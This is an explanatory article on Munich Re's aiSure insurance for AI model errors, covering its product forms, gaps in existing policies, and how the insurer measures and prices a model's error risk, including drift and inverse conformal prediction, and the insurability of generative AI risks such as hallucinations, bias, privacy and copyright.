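# Munich Re's aiSure and the reinsurers' view on insuring AI performance

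## What aiSure covers and why it exists

aiSure is a family of insurance covers for the losses that follow when an AI model makes mistakes. Munich Re, a German company that dates from 1880 and ranks among the world's largest reinsurers, has sold cover of this kind since 2018. A reinsurer insures insurers: it takes on part of the claims that another insurance company may have to pay, in return for part of the premium. Munich Re also owns primary insurers, which sell directly to businesses, and aiSure first reached customers through them. The group had about €60.4 billion of insurance revenue in 2025, according to InsurTech Insights' *Munich Re Reports Strong 2025 Results, Net Profit Exceeds €6.1 Billion*. Size matters here, because part of what an AI start-up buys with aiSure is a creditworthy name behind its promises.

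With aiSure, Munich Re offers to take over the risk that a machine learning model will make errors, provided that someone can measure that risk beforehand. A model learns patterns from past examples and applies them to new cases, and some of its answers will be wrong however well it is built. A fraud detector, for example, will let some stolen cards through and block some honest shoppers. More data and better testing reduce the error rate, but not to zero. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that "No model can ever be perfect", and the company applies this to every kind of machine learning, including generative AI, the models that write text and make images. Most of the evidence about aiSure comes from the people who sell it, but few people who build models would dispute this point.

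### From one fraud model to a product line

Munich Re says the first system it insured, in 2018, was an anti-fraud model, but does not name the client. Intelligent Insurer's *Munich Re invests in Fraugster, seals partnership for fraud detection* (2018) reported that in November of that year it also invested in Fraugster, a Berlin company whose software screened online card payments. Fraugster may well have been the first client. Cover for a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, followed in 2019, according to Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*.

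The policy "found few takers" after its launch at the end of 2018, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022). Business picked up as more companies used machine learning, and Munich Re formed a dedicated team in 2021. The aiSure name seems to be newer than the cover. IT-Online, reporting on the South African launch in 2026, said the name was introduced in Europe four years earlier. Dennis Bertram, who heads AI underwriting at the Bermudian insurer Mosaic, said in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that the early cover "was not branded as AI".

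Michael Berger gave many of the interviews that explain how the cover works. Risk & Insurance's *6 Questions for Munich Re's Michael Berger* (2024) introduced him as head of the team, called Insure AI. Michael von Gablenz now heads the team, but Munich Re gives no date for the change. He has worked on AI risk since 2018, according to Munich Re's *Balancing the promise and peril of AI in insurance*.

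In early 2024 Berger told Risk & Insurance that the team was working through Munich Re's own primary insurers but was open to reinsuring others. Munich Re moved in that direction in 2026 with two partnerships. Insurance Edge reported the first in February in *Mosaic Teams Up With Munich Re on Cyber Cover* (2026). Mosaic underwrites and markets the policies, and Munich Re supplies the technical groundwork. Mosaic initially offers up to 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. The second partner is iTOO Special Risks, a South African specialist underwriter. FAnews dates its announcement to 16 March 2026. iTOO's managing director, Justin Naylor, said in Moonstone's *When AI becomes the risk, who will insure it?* (2026) that an insurer might keep about 5% of the risk on a new product and pass the rest to reinsurers. The insurer's share could rise to 20%, 30% or 50% as it gains experience.

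### Who buys, what triggers payment, who gets the money

aiSure comes in three forms. Munich Re has changed some of the names over the years, and the old ones are still in circulation.

AI vendors buy the cover called Contractual Liabilities. The vendor gives its customer a performance guarantee, promising compensation if the model misses a stated standard, and Munich Re reimburses the vendor for the compensation it owes. Munich Re's *Case Study* (2021) gives Fraugster as an example. If chargebacks (card payments that the bank reverses, typically after fraud) ran higher than expected, Fraugster would compensate its client, and Great Lakes Insurance, a primary insurer within the Munich Re group, would repay Fraugster.

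aiSure is meant to help vendors sell their AI. In the podcast episode *Insuring Non-Determinism* (Deighan and Diesinger, 2025), Peter Bärnreuther, an underwriter on the Munich Re team, explained that start-ups often have a good model but no reputation. A buyer who doubts the model may trust an insurer that has examined it and will pay if it fails. One of Bärnreuther's clients guaranteed that its software would find 100% of the faults in solar panels with no false alarms. A vendor can offer this guarantee even if no model can be perfect, because it means that any missed fault or false alarm can lead to a payment. He noted that the price of the insurance changes with the level guaranteed.

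Own Damages is for a company that uses an AI model in its own operations, whether it built or bought the model. Munich Re sold this version as aiSelf and now also labels it Financial Losses. The insurance pays the company that uses the model for its own losses. In Munich Re's example, a car maker uses AI for the final quality check, and the insurance bears the cost if the model's error rate drifts past the performance threshold and substandard cars leave the factory. *aiSure*, Munich Re's current product page, also lists lost revenue and business interruption under the cover for companies that deploy AI.

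Both vendors and users can buy the third form, General Liability, now also called AI Liabilities. A lawsuit triggers the coverage. For example, an employer that screens job applications with a model nobody can fully explain might face a claim that the model disadvantages a protected group, and the policy covers the resulting damages and losses. Under the newer name, it also covers copyright infringement and other harms from generative AI.

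The two performance covers don't require proof that anyone was negligent. Berger told Risk & Insurance that the trigger is either each single error or an error statistic that exceeds an agreed threshold, whatever the reason. He regards fluctuation in a model's errors as inherent in the model, so a loss can occur without negligence. A policy that required proof of fault would leave the customer to bear such losses.

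Mosaic describes its version as indemnity-based but "parametric-like". Indemnity cover pays the loss suffered. Parametric cover pays a preset sum when a measured value passes a set level, for instance a fixed amount once the wind at a weather station reaches a certain speed. Souter's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* reports Bertram's explanation that the policy pays for actual loss, but starts automatically when the model breaches a threshold that both sides can measure. The policy states this threshold. Bertram gave The Royal Gazette some examples: a valuation model accurate to within 10% of the final sale price, a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects, and a fraud detector that catches at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

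Mosaic promises quick settlement without lengthy investigations. This is plausible for the trigger, since the parties only compare predictions with outcomes, but less plausible for the amount, which someone still has to work out. Some guarantees fix the amount as well. Bärnreuther described a start-up that estimates the health of electric-car batteries from data alone. If an estimate is off by more than 2%, the customer gets back eight times what it paid the start-up for that battery. This looks parametric to the customer, but the start-up's own cover is indemnity insurance because it reimburses what the start-up owes.

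### The gap in existing policies

Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* (2024), a white paper on the United States, is the Insure AI team's fullest answer to whether a company with several insurance policies needs another. The paper finds a gap in existing cover, and Munich Re sells insurance to fill it. But the team thinks existing policies probably cover most physical harm from AI. It also notes that policy wordings vary and that earlier analyses by brokers and one insurer contradicted each other. To find gaps, the team examines three parts of a policy.

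General liability insurance, the standard policy for harm to outsiders, applies only when someone brings a legal claim against the policyholder. If a company loses money because of its own pricing model, nobody is suing it, so the policy doesn't apply.

Next is the insuring agreement, the clause that states what the insurer will pay for. General liability policies cover injury and property damage and often exclude pure economic loss, which is financial loss that results from neither. Technology errors and omissions insurance, which protects technology firms when their product doesn't work properly for a client, can cover pure economic loss. But it requires a "failure" of the product, which Munich Re takes to mean errors so severe or so frequent that using the AI becomes pointless. A chatbot that occasionally invents an answer would probably not qualify. This is an insurer's interpretation,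 and a court might be more generous to the policyholder.

But many policies exclude discrimination claims, punitive damages or settlements with regulators, all of which could plausibly result from a biased model.

The white paper's main example is a bank that used to hire human valuers before granting mortgages and now uses an in-house AI model. The model values a house too high, the borrower becomes insolvent, and the bank forecloses and sells at a loss. If an outside valuer failed to do the job or did it negligently, the valuer's professional indemnity insurance could cover the bank's loss. An in-house model comes with no such policy. The bank's loss is a pure economic loss, and in Munich Re's reading none of the bank's usual policies covers it.

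Munich Re puts the loss at the difference between the wrong valuation and the true value, which is slightly too simple. Suppose the model values a $400,000 house at $500,000 and the bank lends 80% of the valuation. It has lent $400,000, and a sale at the true value repays the loan before costs. The bank starts to lose money once the overvaluation exceeds the borrower's own stake. The loss becomes serious when the model makes the same mistake on many houses at once, a danger the white paper also raises.

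Professional indemnity insurance left the bank to bear a valuer's honest, careful mistakes. The new performance cover pays even if nobody was at fault, but only past the threshold. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, an older account of the same bank, used a different test, under which Munich Re would pay if the AI made a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. That seems much harder to establish, since someone would have to reconstruct what the human would have done. If the bank instead bought its model from a vendor, it could hold the vendor responsible, but it would need either a legal claim or a performance guarantee. Mosaic insures such guarantees. Bertram's example, in Souter's report, is a valuation model that consistently misleads a mortgage lender.

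Whether a company needs aiSure also depends on how much it leaves to the model. Stefano Cavalieri, iTOO's product lead, told IT-Online that if a person still reviews the output, as when a lawyer checks an AI draft, the loss belongs under professional indemnity insurance. He sees a need for aiSure where the model makes critical decisions alone.

### Silent AI

The bank faces a loss that no policy covers. Insurers also worry about the reverse case, which the industry calls silent AI, where existing policies may cover AI losses that nobody named or priced. Much of the policy wording predates the technology. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that when corporate clients ask whether they are already covered, often neither the client, the broker nor Munich Re knows. One faulty system might also lead to claims on several policies at once, and an insurer that wrote all of them could owe far more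 than it planned for.

When Munich Re published the white paper in 2024, insurers had not begun to exclude AI expressly. Munich Re predicted that they would, as they had with cyberattacks, where broad exclusions pushed customers towards separate cyber policies. Munich Re sells separate AI policies and so stands to gain from such exclusions, but its prediction has largely come true. *Cyber re/insurance market hits new high as AI risks reshape coverage* (Araullo, 2026) reports that Verisk's ISO, which drafts standard wordings for American insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI on 1 January 2026. About 82% of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms, though the exclusions are optional add-ons. Some insurers have also asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI losses, according to *AI makes mistakes?* (Lucas).

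Other companies explicitly cover AI risks. Araullo noted that Armilla, a start-up, sells cover of up to $25 million for invented answers, deteriorating models and regulatory breaches, and that Testudo, which launched in January 2026, insures against lawsuits over generative AI. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB has a liability policy for small businesses sued over their use of AI, as Reinsurance News' *Munich Re's HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses* reported. Beazley confirmed in September 2026 that its cyber policies cover AI, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026). The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, observes that insurers who extend older policies to generative AI typically add conditions or reduce the coverage limits.

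The ISO exclusions concern generative AI, but most of the clients Munich Re names sell models that classify or predict. The bank would have had a coverage gap even without these exclusions, because its policies left out pure economic loss long before insurers mentioned AI.

### What is public about sales and losses

Munich Re's product page names about ten aiSure clients, including LiveEO, which checks satellite images for deforestation, and SeismicAI, which gives early warning of earthquakes. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger in October 2025 that vendors bring in more business than corporate users do, and that IT security is by far the largest field. Munich Re's published material and staff interviews don't include the number of policies, premium income, total claims paid or loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims). There appears to be no public loss record for aiSure.

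The nearest thing to a sales figure comes from a client, MKIII, an American start-up with 11 employees that screens borrowers for credit unions and community banks. Its service includes insurance against its screening model's errors. According to Lucas, MKIII told the Financial Times that its lenders had together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. Munich Re is only one of the reinsurers involved.

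The evidence on claims is anecdotal but fairly specific. Berger described two kinds of claim to Risk & Insurance. In one, a fraud model's performance dropped because it happened to receive more difficult cases than its training data had contained. In the other, the relation between the model's inputs and the right answers changed, the client noticed too late, and restoring performance took a couple of months. He had not seen a loss caused by a data scientist's mistake. Bärnreuther described a card-fraud model that had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. When ordinary customers began to make such bookings during the COVID lockdowns, false alarms and missed frauds both rose. The client could not retrain the model fast enough, and Munich Re had "several small losses". Neither man named the client, so this may be Berger's second case.

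So Munich Re has had at least a few losses on the cover, all small as far as anyone has said. Demand is also hard to gauge. In a Munich Re survey that Araullo reported, 63% of executives said they wanted insurance against AI risks, which does not show that they would buy it. More than 100 prospective clients had approached iTOO within months of its launch, yet Naylor told Moonstone that he did not expect to write hundreds of policies in the first year. Confirmed AI losses across the wider market also remain limited, according to Allianz's *AI Risk*, partly because it is often hard to prove that AI played a role. Munich Re's few small losses could reflect careful underwriting or simply a small number of policies, and an outsider cannot tell which without figures.

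## How Munich Re measures and prices a model's errors

Insurers usually set prices from past claims. AI models have little claims history, so Munich Re looks at their past mistakes instead. A card-fraud detector makes thousands of predictions a day, and the bank eventually learns which ones were wrong. Those records give an insurer a good estimate of how the model performs now, but predicting how it will perform next year is much harder.

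### From application to premium

Suppose a developer wants to promise customers that its fraud detector will catch 99% of frauds. The developer first fills in a form about what the model does, what type it is and how the developer measures performance. Munich Re's data scientists then talk to the people who built it. Bärnreuther told Deighan and Diesinger that the team still looks at every case individually, although Munich Re also says it has methods for pricing a model's performance risk automatically and in real time.

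The team first reviews how the developer built and maintains the model. Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications*, an article based on an interview with Berger, lists the steps under review: generating the data, labelling it, training, testing, monitoring and retraining. Labelling matters because the measured error rate changes if the bank changes its definition of fraud halfway through the year, even though the model is the same. For a specialised model the team brings in colleagues from other fields, such as cybersecurity experts for a malware detector.

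The review should identify ways the model could fail. The training data may not resemble the customer's transactions, fraudsters may change their methods, or an update may make the model worse.

Next, the team estimates future underperformance from past results. *Insuring AI*, a set of slides from 2023, lists what the team looks at, which includes stress tests, variation over time, variation between subsets of the data, and the business outlook. Jascha Prosiegel, then the team's underwriting lead for North America, presented the slides to the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance mathematicians. Variation matters because an average can hide periods or subsets with worse results. For example, a detector that caught 99.4% of frauds over a year might have caught 99.9% in ten months and only 97% in the other two.

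Berger told Emerj that choosing the threshold depends on a good estimate of the performance measure's probability distribution, not just its average. Munich Re and the developer also agree on the conditions in which the model works reliably, and the guarantee applies only in those conditions. A detector tested on card payments in Germany would not automatically be covered for bank transfers in Brazil.

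Prosiegel described the product as insurance against errors "above expectation" and compared it with ordinary reinsurance. A reinsurer expects a certain level of claims from a portfolio of policies and bears the risk that claims exceed that level. Similarly, a model's predictions form a portfolio with an expected error rate.

The premium depends on the quality of the model and the stability of its performance. According to Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, the team estimates how likely underperformance is and how severe it would be. None of these documents gives a formula for the premium. Lucas reported von Gablenz as saying that Munich Re is comfortable with error rates from very low to high because the premium reflects them. A mediocre model with steady results may therefore be easier to insure than an excellent one whose performance occasionally drops sharply.

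### Monitoring and payment

Policies run for one year, so Munich Re can change the price or withdraw each year. Bärnreuther said the team also judges how fast the developer can retrain and redeploy the model if circumstances change, as they did for the fraud model that failed during the COVID lockdowns.

Some applications run on a foundation model that another company maintains and may update without warning. Munich Re requires closer monitoring of these applications, and its white paper lists three possible changes to the policy: pausing the cover, moving the threshold or adjusting the fee. Pausing makes sense for the insurer but leaves the customer without cover just when the model has become less reliable.

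After a costly mistake, the customer sends the developer proof of the loss, and the developer passes it on to Munich Re to claim reimbursement. The claim relies on a record of what the model predicted and what turned out to be true. The developer usually keeps that record, so Munich Re has to worry that the developer will exaggerate the model's failures. Berger's answer, in the Emerj interview, is that the payment grows with the shortfall. A small exaggeration therefore earns only a small payment.

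### Covariate shift and concept drift

Past results predict future ones only if conditions stay similar. Prosiegel's slides distinguish two ways conditions can change. Here X stands for a model's inputs, such as the amount and location of a card payment, and Y for the correct answer, such as whether the payment is fraudulent.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from P(X) in training to P̃(X) in use. A fraud detector trained mostly on supermarket payments might suddenly receive many payments for flights. A flight payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as before, but the model receives more of them and may be bad at classifying them.

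In concept drift, the relation between inputs and answers changes from P(Y|X) to P̃(Y|X). The same payment now has a different chance of being fraudulent because fraudsters have changed their methods or honest customers have changed their habits. Bärnreuther gives the example of a company that used AI to value houses. The model's valuations did not reflect that prices had begun to drop, and the company lost more than $300 million.

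Covariate shift and concept drift often occur together. During the lockdowns, short-term hotel bookings became more common, which is covariate shift, and they stopped being a good sign of fraud, which is concept drift. The distinction still matters to an insurer, because it can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone and correct for it before anyone knows the right answers, but it can detect concept drift only once those answers are known.

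### Estimating the chance of a large error

Munich Re's FAQ refers readers interested in its pricing methods to two research papers. In the earlier one, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) study how likely a model that predicts a number is to miss by more than a tolerated amount. One of their examples is a model that estimates a battery's health. Two of the six authors are at Oxford and four, including Berger, are at Munich Re.

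They start from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. The user chooses a probability, say 95%, and the method gives a range that contains the true value at least that often. It needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, such as a bell curve. An insurer has the opposite problem. The contract already fixes the range, and the insurer needs the probability. Singh and colleagues therefore run the method backwards and call the result inverse conformal prediction:

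1. Take a set of past cases that the model did not see in training, and record how far each prediction was from the truth. These are the calibration cases.
2. Take a new case of the kind the policy will cover. Nobody needs to know the true answer yet.
3. Find the widest conformal range that still fits inside the tolerated interval. The chance of a miss that belongs to this range is the estimate for that case.
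4. Repeat for many new cases and average the estimates.

Write I(X) for the tolerated interval around a prediction and α for the expected value of that average. The authors prove that

P(Y ∈ I(X)) ≥ 1 − cα

The true value falls inside the tolerated interval with a probability of at least 1 − cα. The constant c is 1 for the basic version of the method, which keeps the training and calibration cases separate. It is 2 for a version that uses the data more efficiently, though in experiments that version behaves as if c were about 1. The bound holds because the conformal range lies within the tolerated interval, so the interval contains the true value at least as often as the range does. On average, the estimate therefore does not understate the risk.

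In the simplest case, the tolerance is fixed and equal in both directions, the inputs don't shift, and the method mostly counts large errors. Suppose a battery model may be off by two percentage points either way, and 19 of 999 calibration batteries had a larger error. The estimated chance of a large error is (19 + 1)/1000, or 2%. The method adds the 1 because the new battery's error is still unknown and might be large. A formula in the paper's appendix leaves out the 1 and would give 1.9%, but the general definition gives 2%.

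The method becomes more useful when the inputs shift. Suppose 111 of the 999 batteries were old and accounted for 11 of the 19 large errors, and a new customer's fleet is one-third old. Old batteries are three times as common in that fleet as in the calibration set, so each should count three times as much, and each newer battery somewhat less. The weight is the ratio P̃(X)/P(X). Even before any batteries in the new fleet are tested, these weights raise the estimate from 2% to about 4%.

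### How well the method works

Singh and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, for which they could closely approximate the true risk. They generated datasets of up to 1,000 cases from a formula with two inputs and random noise. They then fitted four types of model, ranging from a straight-line fit to a much more accurate one, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The predicted quantity averaged about 85, and the tolerance was 10 either way. For every model and dataset size, the estimated risk was on average slightly higher than the true risk, consistent with the proof. Estimates from the basic version of the method varied more from trial to trial than those from versions that use the data more efficiently.

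Under a mild shift in the inputs, all versions remained conservative. Under a strong shift, the weighted versions remained conservative, but the unweighted ones understated the risk. The weighted estimates also became much more scattered, so an insurer relying on a single estimate could still be far from the true risk.

The guarantee's probability is an average over cases, so it shouldn't be read as a promise about a particular policy. In the battery example, the overall 2% combines about 1% for newer batteries and 10% for old ones, so a customer with only old batteries would face the 10% figure. Conformal prediction generally offers only such average guarantees. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider them insufficient for many practical uses.

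The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an insurer has only one. If the battery model's true rate of large errors were 2.5%, the insurer would still have about a 13% chance of finding 19 or fewer in 999 cases. A careful underwriter would add a margin for this uncertainty.

The correction for shift needs the right weights. Singh and colleagues could assume they knew these weights because they had created the shift themselves. An insurer would have to estimate them from data and would need to know what next year's inputs will look like.

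The proof also assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same, so it does not cover concept drift. The paper gives finance and economics as fields where behaviour can change abruptly, and leaves such changes to future work. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) compared eight supply-chain prediction tasks that went through the same COVID shift and found that the guarantees weakened by very different amounts. Lee proposes checking beforehand how heavily a model relies on its single most important input. Such a check might have been useful for the fraud model that had learned to associate hotel bookings with fraud.

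### Models that choose between categories

A fraud detector picks a category rather than predicting a number, so "how far off" has no obvious meaning. The later paper, *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024), extends the method to such models and compares it with existing techniques for estimating how often a model picks the wrong category. Most classifiers give a probability that each answer is correct, but it is often too high, and the existing techniques correct it using past results.

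The tests used five collections of images and a range of models, with results averaged over 100 random splits of the data. No technique did best in every test. Inverse conformal prediction generally did best on the three collections with about 100 categories or fewer. On the two with more categories, it overstated the risk, and histogram binning was more accurate. Histogram binning is a simpler technique that groups predictions by the model's confidence score and then uses each group's actual success rate. Isotonic regression was often accurate but usually understated the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake for an insurer.

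Inverse conformal prediction almost always erred on the safe side in these tests, but the authors have no proof that it must. For numerical predictions, they chose a range that fits inside the tolerated interval. For categories, the same approach gave estimates far above the true risk, so they chose a set of categories that contains the model's answer and may be larger. A larger set contains the truth more often, so the proof no longer works. The method worked well with few calibration cases, which would help a start-up with a short record. The authors do not address drift, although they write that most practical problems have it.

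### A worked example of the price

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Munich Re. A bank faces 10,000 frauds a year. The vendor promises to catch 99% of them, which allows 100 misses, and pays $500 for each miss beyond that. Testing suggests that the model misses 0.8%, or 80 a year. There is a 5% chance that drift raises the miss rate to 1.2%, or 120, for the whole year. For a given miss rate, the model misses each fraud independently of the others.

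Without drift, the vendor will usually owe nothing. Bad luck alone pushes the number of misses above 100 in about one year in 80, so the average cost without drift is about $25 a year. If the model drifts, it misses about 20 too many, which costs about $10,000. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an expected cost of about $530, of which about $500 comes from drift. The table shows the same calculation for other promises.

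| Promised catch rate | Expected cost without drift | Expected cost with drift | Expected cost with a 5% chance of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | almost $0 | almost $0 | almost $0 |
| 99% | $25 | $10,000 | $530 |
| 100% | $40,000 | $60,000 | $41,000 |

The price of the 99% promise depends almost entirely on the assumed 5% chance of drift, the number for which there is the least evidence. If the chance is really 10%, the expected cost nearly doubles, and testing on last year's transactions would not reveal this. Most of the expected cost of the 100% promise comes from ordinary errors, which past data predict quite well. That guarantee is much more expensive, but its price can be estimated with a smaller percentage error. An actual premium would also include the insurer's expenses, a profit and a margin for uncertainty.

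Real policies may define the payable loss differently. *Insuring Generative AI* also uses a 99% fraud guarantee, and says that if the model underperforms, Munich Re pays "the losses incurred". If that means every missed fraud once the model crosses the threshold, not just the excess above it, the expected cost in the example rises from $530 to about $3,500.

### What insured clients promise

raicoon (2023), an Austrian company whose software monitors solar plants, is the company behind the 100% guarantee that Bärnreuther described. It compensates the customer's whole loss from any missed fault or false alarm. The announcement describes the software as detecting all "measurable" faults, so a fault that leaves no trace in the plant's data may fall outside the promise. With a guarantee like this, the premium has to include the expected errors as well as the unexpected ones. Bärnreuther said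 that raicoon's system raised energy output by 6% and cut operating costs by 25%.

For card fraud, the notes to Bärnreuther's podcast interview mention a guarantee of 99.9%. This would allow only ten misses a year in the example above.

The start-up with the battery guarantee is TWAICE, a German company. Accounts differ on what it pays back eightfold. Carrier Management added "for the battery" in brackets when it quoted Berger, which would make the payment very large. TWAICE says it pays eight times the price of the analytics, which is much less and may have little to do with what a wrong estimate costs the customer.

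Mortgage screening is the hardest of these uses to insure. According to Munich Re, MKIII's model uses more than 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on more than 5 million loan records. Armilla AI (2025) separately evaluated the model and issued its own warranty, which pays if accuracy falls below a verified level. Lucas reported that MKIII's co-founder, Bryan Adler, told the Financial Times, "The main value is the capital relief." With insurance, lenders can hold less capital against their loans.

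The cover that Lucas describes pays for "excess errors", meaning defaults above the predicted rate that occur because the model was wrong. It does not pay for defaults caused by a rise in interest rates, an economic shock or a change in regulation. Model error is difficult to separate from these causes in practice. In a recession, borrowers with the same profile default more often, which is both concept drift and an economic shock. Munich Re says its own cover for MKIII includes data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior", so the two insurers may differ on which of these losses they cover.

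The web page for Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* carries a summary of the Financial Times report. According to the summary, underwriting depends on credible data, expected error rates and continuous monitoring, and some insurers worry about long-term exposure. This exposure is a particular problem with mortgages. A bank learns of a missed card fraud within weeks or months, but a borrower may default years after the model approved the loan. By then, the lender may have approved thousands more loans with the same model.

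## Which AI risks can be priced and which cannot

Munich Re will insure an AI risk if both sides can define what counts as a failure, someone can measure how often it happens on data that resemble the model's real work, and the failure rate is stable enough to estimate next year's. Berger told Willard (2024), in *AI brings systematic accumulation risk potential towards portfolios*, that a risk is not insurable if the developer's tests are not robust enough to estimate the probability of an error.

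Nobody has to understand how the model reaches its answers. Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, takes a similar view in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a Geneva Association report by Jia, Eling and Wang (2025). He argues that people can judge a generative AI application by how well it predicts, even though they don't understand its inner workings.

A card-fraud detector meets the first two conditions easily. Generative AI is harder to insure because a question can have many good answers. *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper Munich Re published in February 2024, examines the technology's risks one by one. The company's current offer goes further than the paper, mainly on copyright.

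### Hallucinations and harmful content

A hallucination is a false statement that a generative model presents as fact. Harmful content ranges from hate speech to instructions for building a bomb. Munich Re regards both as performance errors, like a missed case of fraud, and sets conditions for insuring them.

Suppose an airline's chatbot answers questions about refunds. The policy would cover only that task, because a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another. Munich Re's example was GPT-4, which did very well in verbal exams but could not solve complex programming problems. Current models are far better, but the argument holds as long as performance differs between tasks. The developer would restrict the inputs, for instance by having the chatbot refuse questions about anything but refunds. Munich Re and the developer would agree on what counts as an error, such as an answer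 that contradicts the airline's refund rules. Someone would test the chatbot on a representative sample of questions and keep testing it during the policy. Each answer would be either right or wrong, so the insurer could count errors as it does for a fraud detector.

This is an easy case because the airline has written rules. If a chatbot instead summarises legal files, two lawyers may disagree about whether a summary left out something important. If they disagree on 5% of summaries, a guarantee of at most 2% errors is hard to verify. Munich Re suggests comparing the output with the expected answer using numerical representations that place similar texts close together. This allows for different wordings, but a summary with one wrong date may be very close to a correct one.

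Representative tests are also difficult when the data are confidential, as in medicine and law. In these cases, Munich Re would accept continuous testing that uses human feedback.

Tomo Asaka, a manager at the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, is more sceptical about restricting the task. Asaka writes in the report by Jia and colleagues that even in a specialised application, a general-purpose language model can respond to so many kinds of query that it is extremely difficult to anticipate every incident. The objection is stronger for harmful content than for refunds, because people who want harmful content look for inputs that the tests missed.

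If an update to the underlying foundation model doubles the chatbot's errors, Munich Re can pause the cover or change its terms, for instance by raising a 2% threshold to 4%. The developer or its customers then bear the cost of the change, and Munich Re mainly pays for losses that happen before anyone notices the update's effect.

Tests like these estimate how often a chatbot goes wrong but not how much each error costs. The airline can work out the cost of a wrong refund, but nobody can do the same for bomb-making instructions, which usually lead to nothing but could lead to many deaths. Munich Re caps its exposure with a maximum payout, which Berger put at €5 million to €50 million per model in an interview with Insurance Business. The client bears any loss beyond that.

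### Bias

Berger told Risk & Insurance that he treats discrimination as another kind of error. The parties choose a fairness metric, a number that compares how the model treats different groups or individuals, and agree on how much disparity to tolerate. Munich Re can then use its existing methods to estimate how likely the model is to exceed that tolerance.

But a court may not use the same metric. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. A screening model selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and nobody else. The model is fair by one common metric, because qualified men and women have the same chance of being selected. But it selects 40% of all men and 24% of all women, a ratio of 0.6. US hiring guidelines have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and the employer might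 have to defend its definition of "qualified" in court. Selecting equal shares of men and women would avoid this problem but fail the first metric.

Munich Re acknowledges that some fairness metrics are mutually exclusive and that a lawsuit can succeed even if the model does well on the agreed metric. Its researchers have also studied fairness to individuals. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can satisfy a group metric and still be biased against particular people. The paper's method scores each possible prediction as if the applicant were a man and then as if she were a woman, and combines the scores so the range of predictions is the same either way. This requires a causal model of how an applicant's sex affects everything else in the application, such as career breaks. The two sides in a lawsuit would probably dispute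 that model.

What triggers a payout determines who bears the risk that the metric and the law give different results. If a policy pays only when the metric crosses a threshold, an employer could lose a lawsuit and receive nothing. aiSure's liability cover is triggered by lawsuits, so Munich Re may have to pay even if the model passed the agreed test. Munich Re then needs to estimate how often courts will disagree with the metric, and there are few rulings to go by. One case it cites is a tutoring company's $365,000 settlement with a US regulator over its hiring software.

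### Privacy and copyright

To assess privacy risk, Munich Re proposes testing the model with a large number of simulated attacks, such as attempts to reconstruct the training data or to find out whether a particular person's record is in it. If 20 of 10,000 attacks succeed, the success rate is 0.2%. To calculate an expected loss, the insurer also needs to know how many attacks criminals will attempt and how much each success will cost, which the test does not measure. The success rate can also go out of date as attackers invent new methods, much as a fraud model's error rate does.

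The estimate is firmer if the developer trained the model with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to limit the influence of any single record. Let P be the probability of some result when the training data include a person's record, and P′ the probability without it. In its basic form, differential privacy guarantees that

P ≤ e^ε × P′

With ε = 0.1, including the record raises the probability of any result by at most about 11%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but usually a less accurate model. The law uses vaguer terms. One US definition of personal information includes anything that can identify someone when combined with other information, so a model could satisfy the formula and still be illegal.

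A similar technique for copyright compares how likely the model is to produce an image with how likely it would be if the protected work had been missing from its training data. If the two probabilities are close, the model probably didn't copy. In March 2024 Berger told Willard that Munich Re could insure copyright infringement if the developer used statistical techniques that made it possible to estimate the probability of infringement.

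For other models, testers can generate a sample of images and score each one for similarity to protected works. Suppose 50 of 10,000 images score above 0.9 and 400 score above 0.8. The estimated frequency of infringement is then 0.5% or 4%, depending on which threshold is used, and no court has set one.

Munich Re now offers copyright cover anyway. According to the FAQ on Munich Re's website, its IP Liability policy protects both providers and users of generative AI against lawsuits over output that is "substantially similar" to a protected work, and pays legal costs. The FAQ lists no technical preconditions. It is less clear whether the policy would cover a lawsuit over training on protected works. The insurer can at least get some idea of the cost from US law, which caps statutory damages at $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, although the owner can claim actual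 losses instead.

Munich Re's position on privacy is less clear. In 2024 the company expected the risk of data breaches to become quantifiable "at some point". On its current product page, it names discrimination, copyright, hallucinations and regulatory fines as examples of liabilities, but mentions privacy only in a general list of AI risks.

### Environmental harm, AI agents and catastrophes

The 2024 white paper ruled out cover for environmental harm, mainly from the energy and water that training uses, because its implications for society were still unclear. Part of this risk would be fairly easy to measure. Berger told Risk & Insurance that a model might need retraining more often than expected, and a company could read the extra cost off its electricity bill. But the damage from emissions isn't a model error, and nobody could trace it to a particular client.

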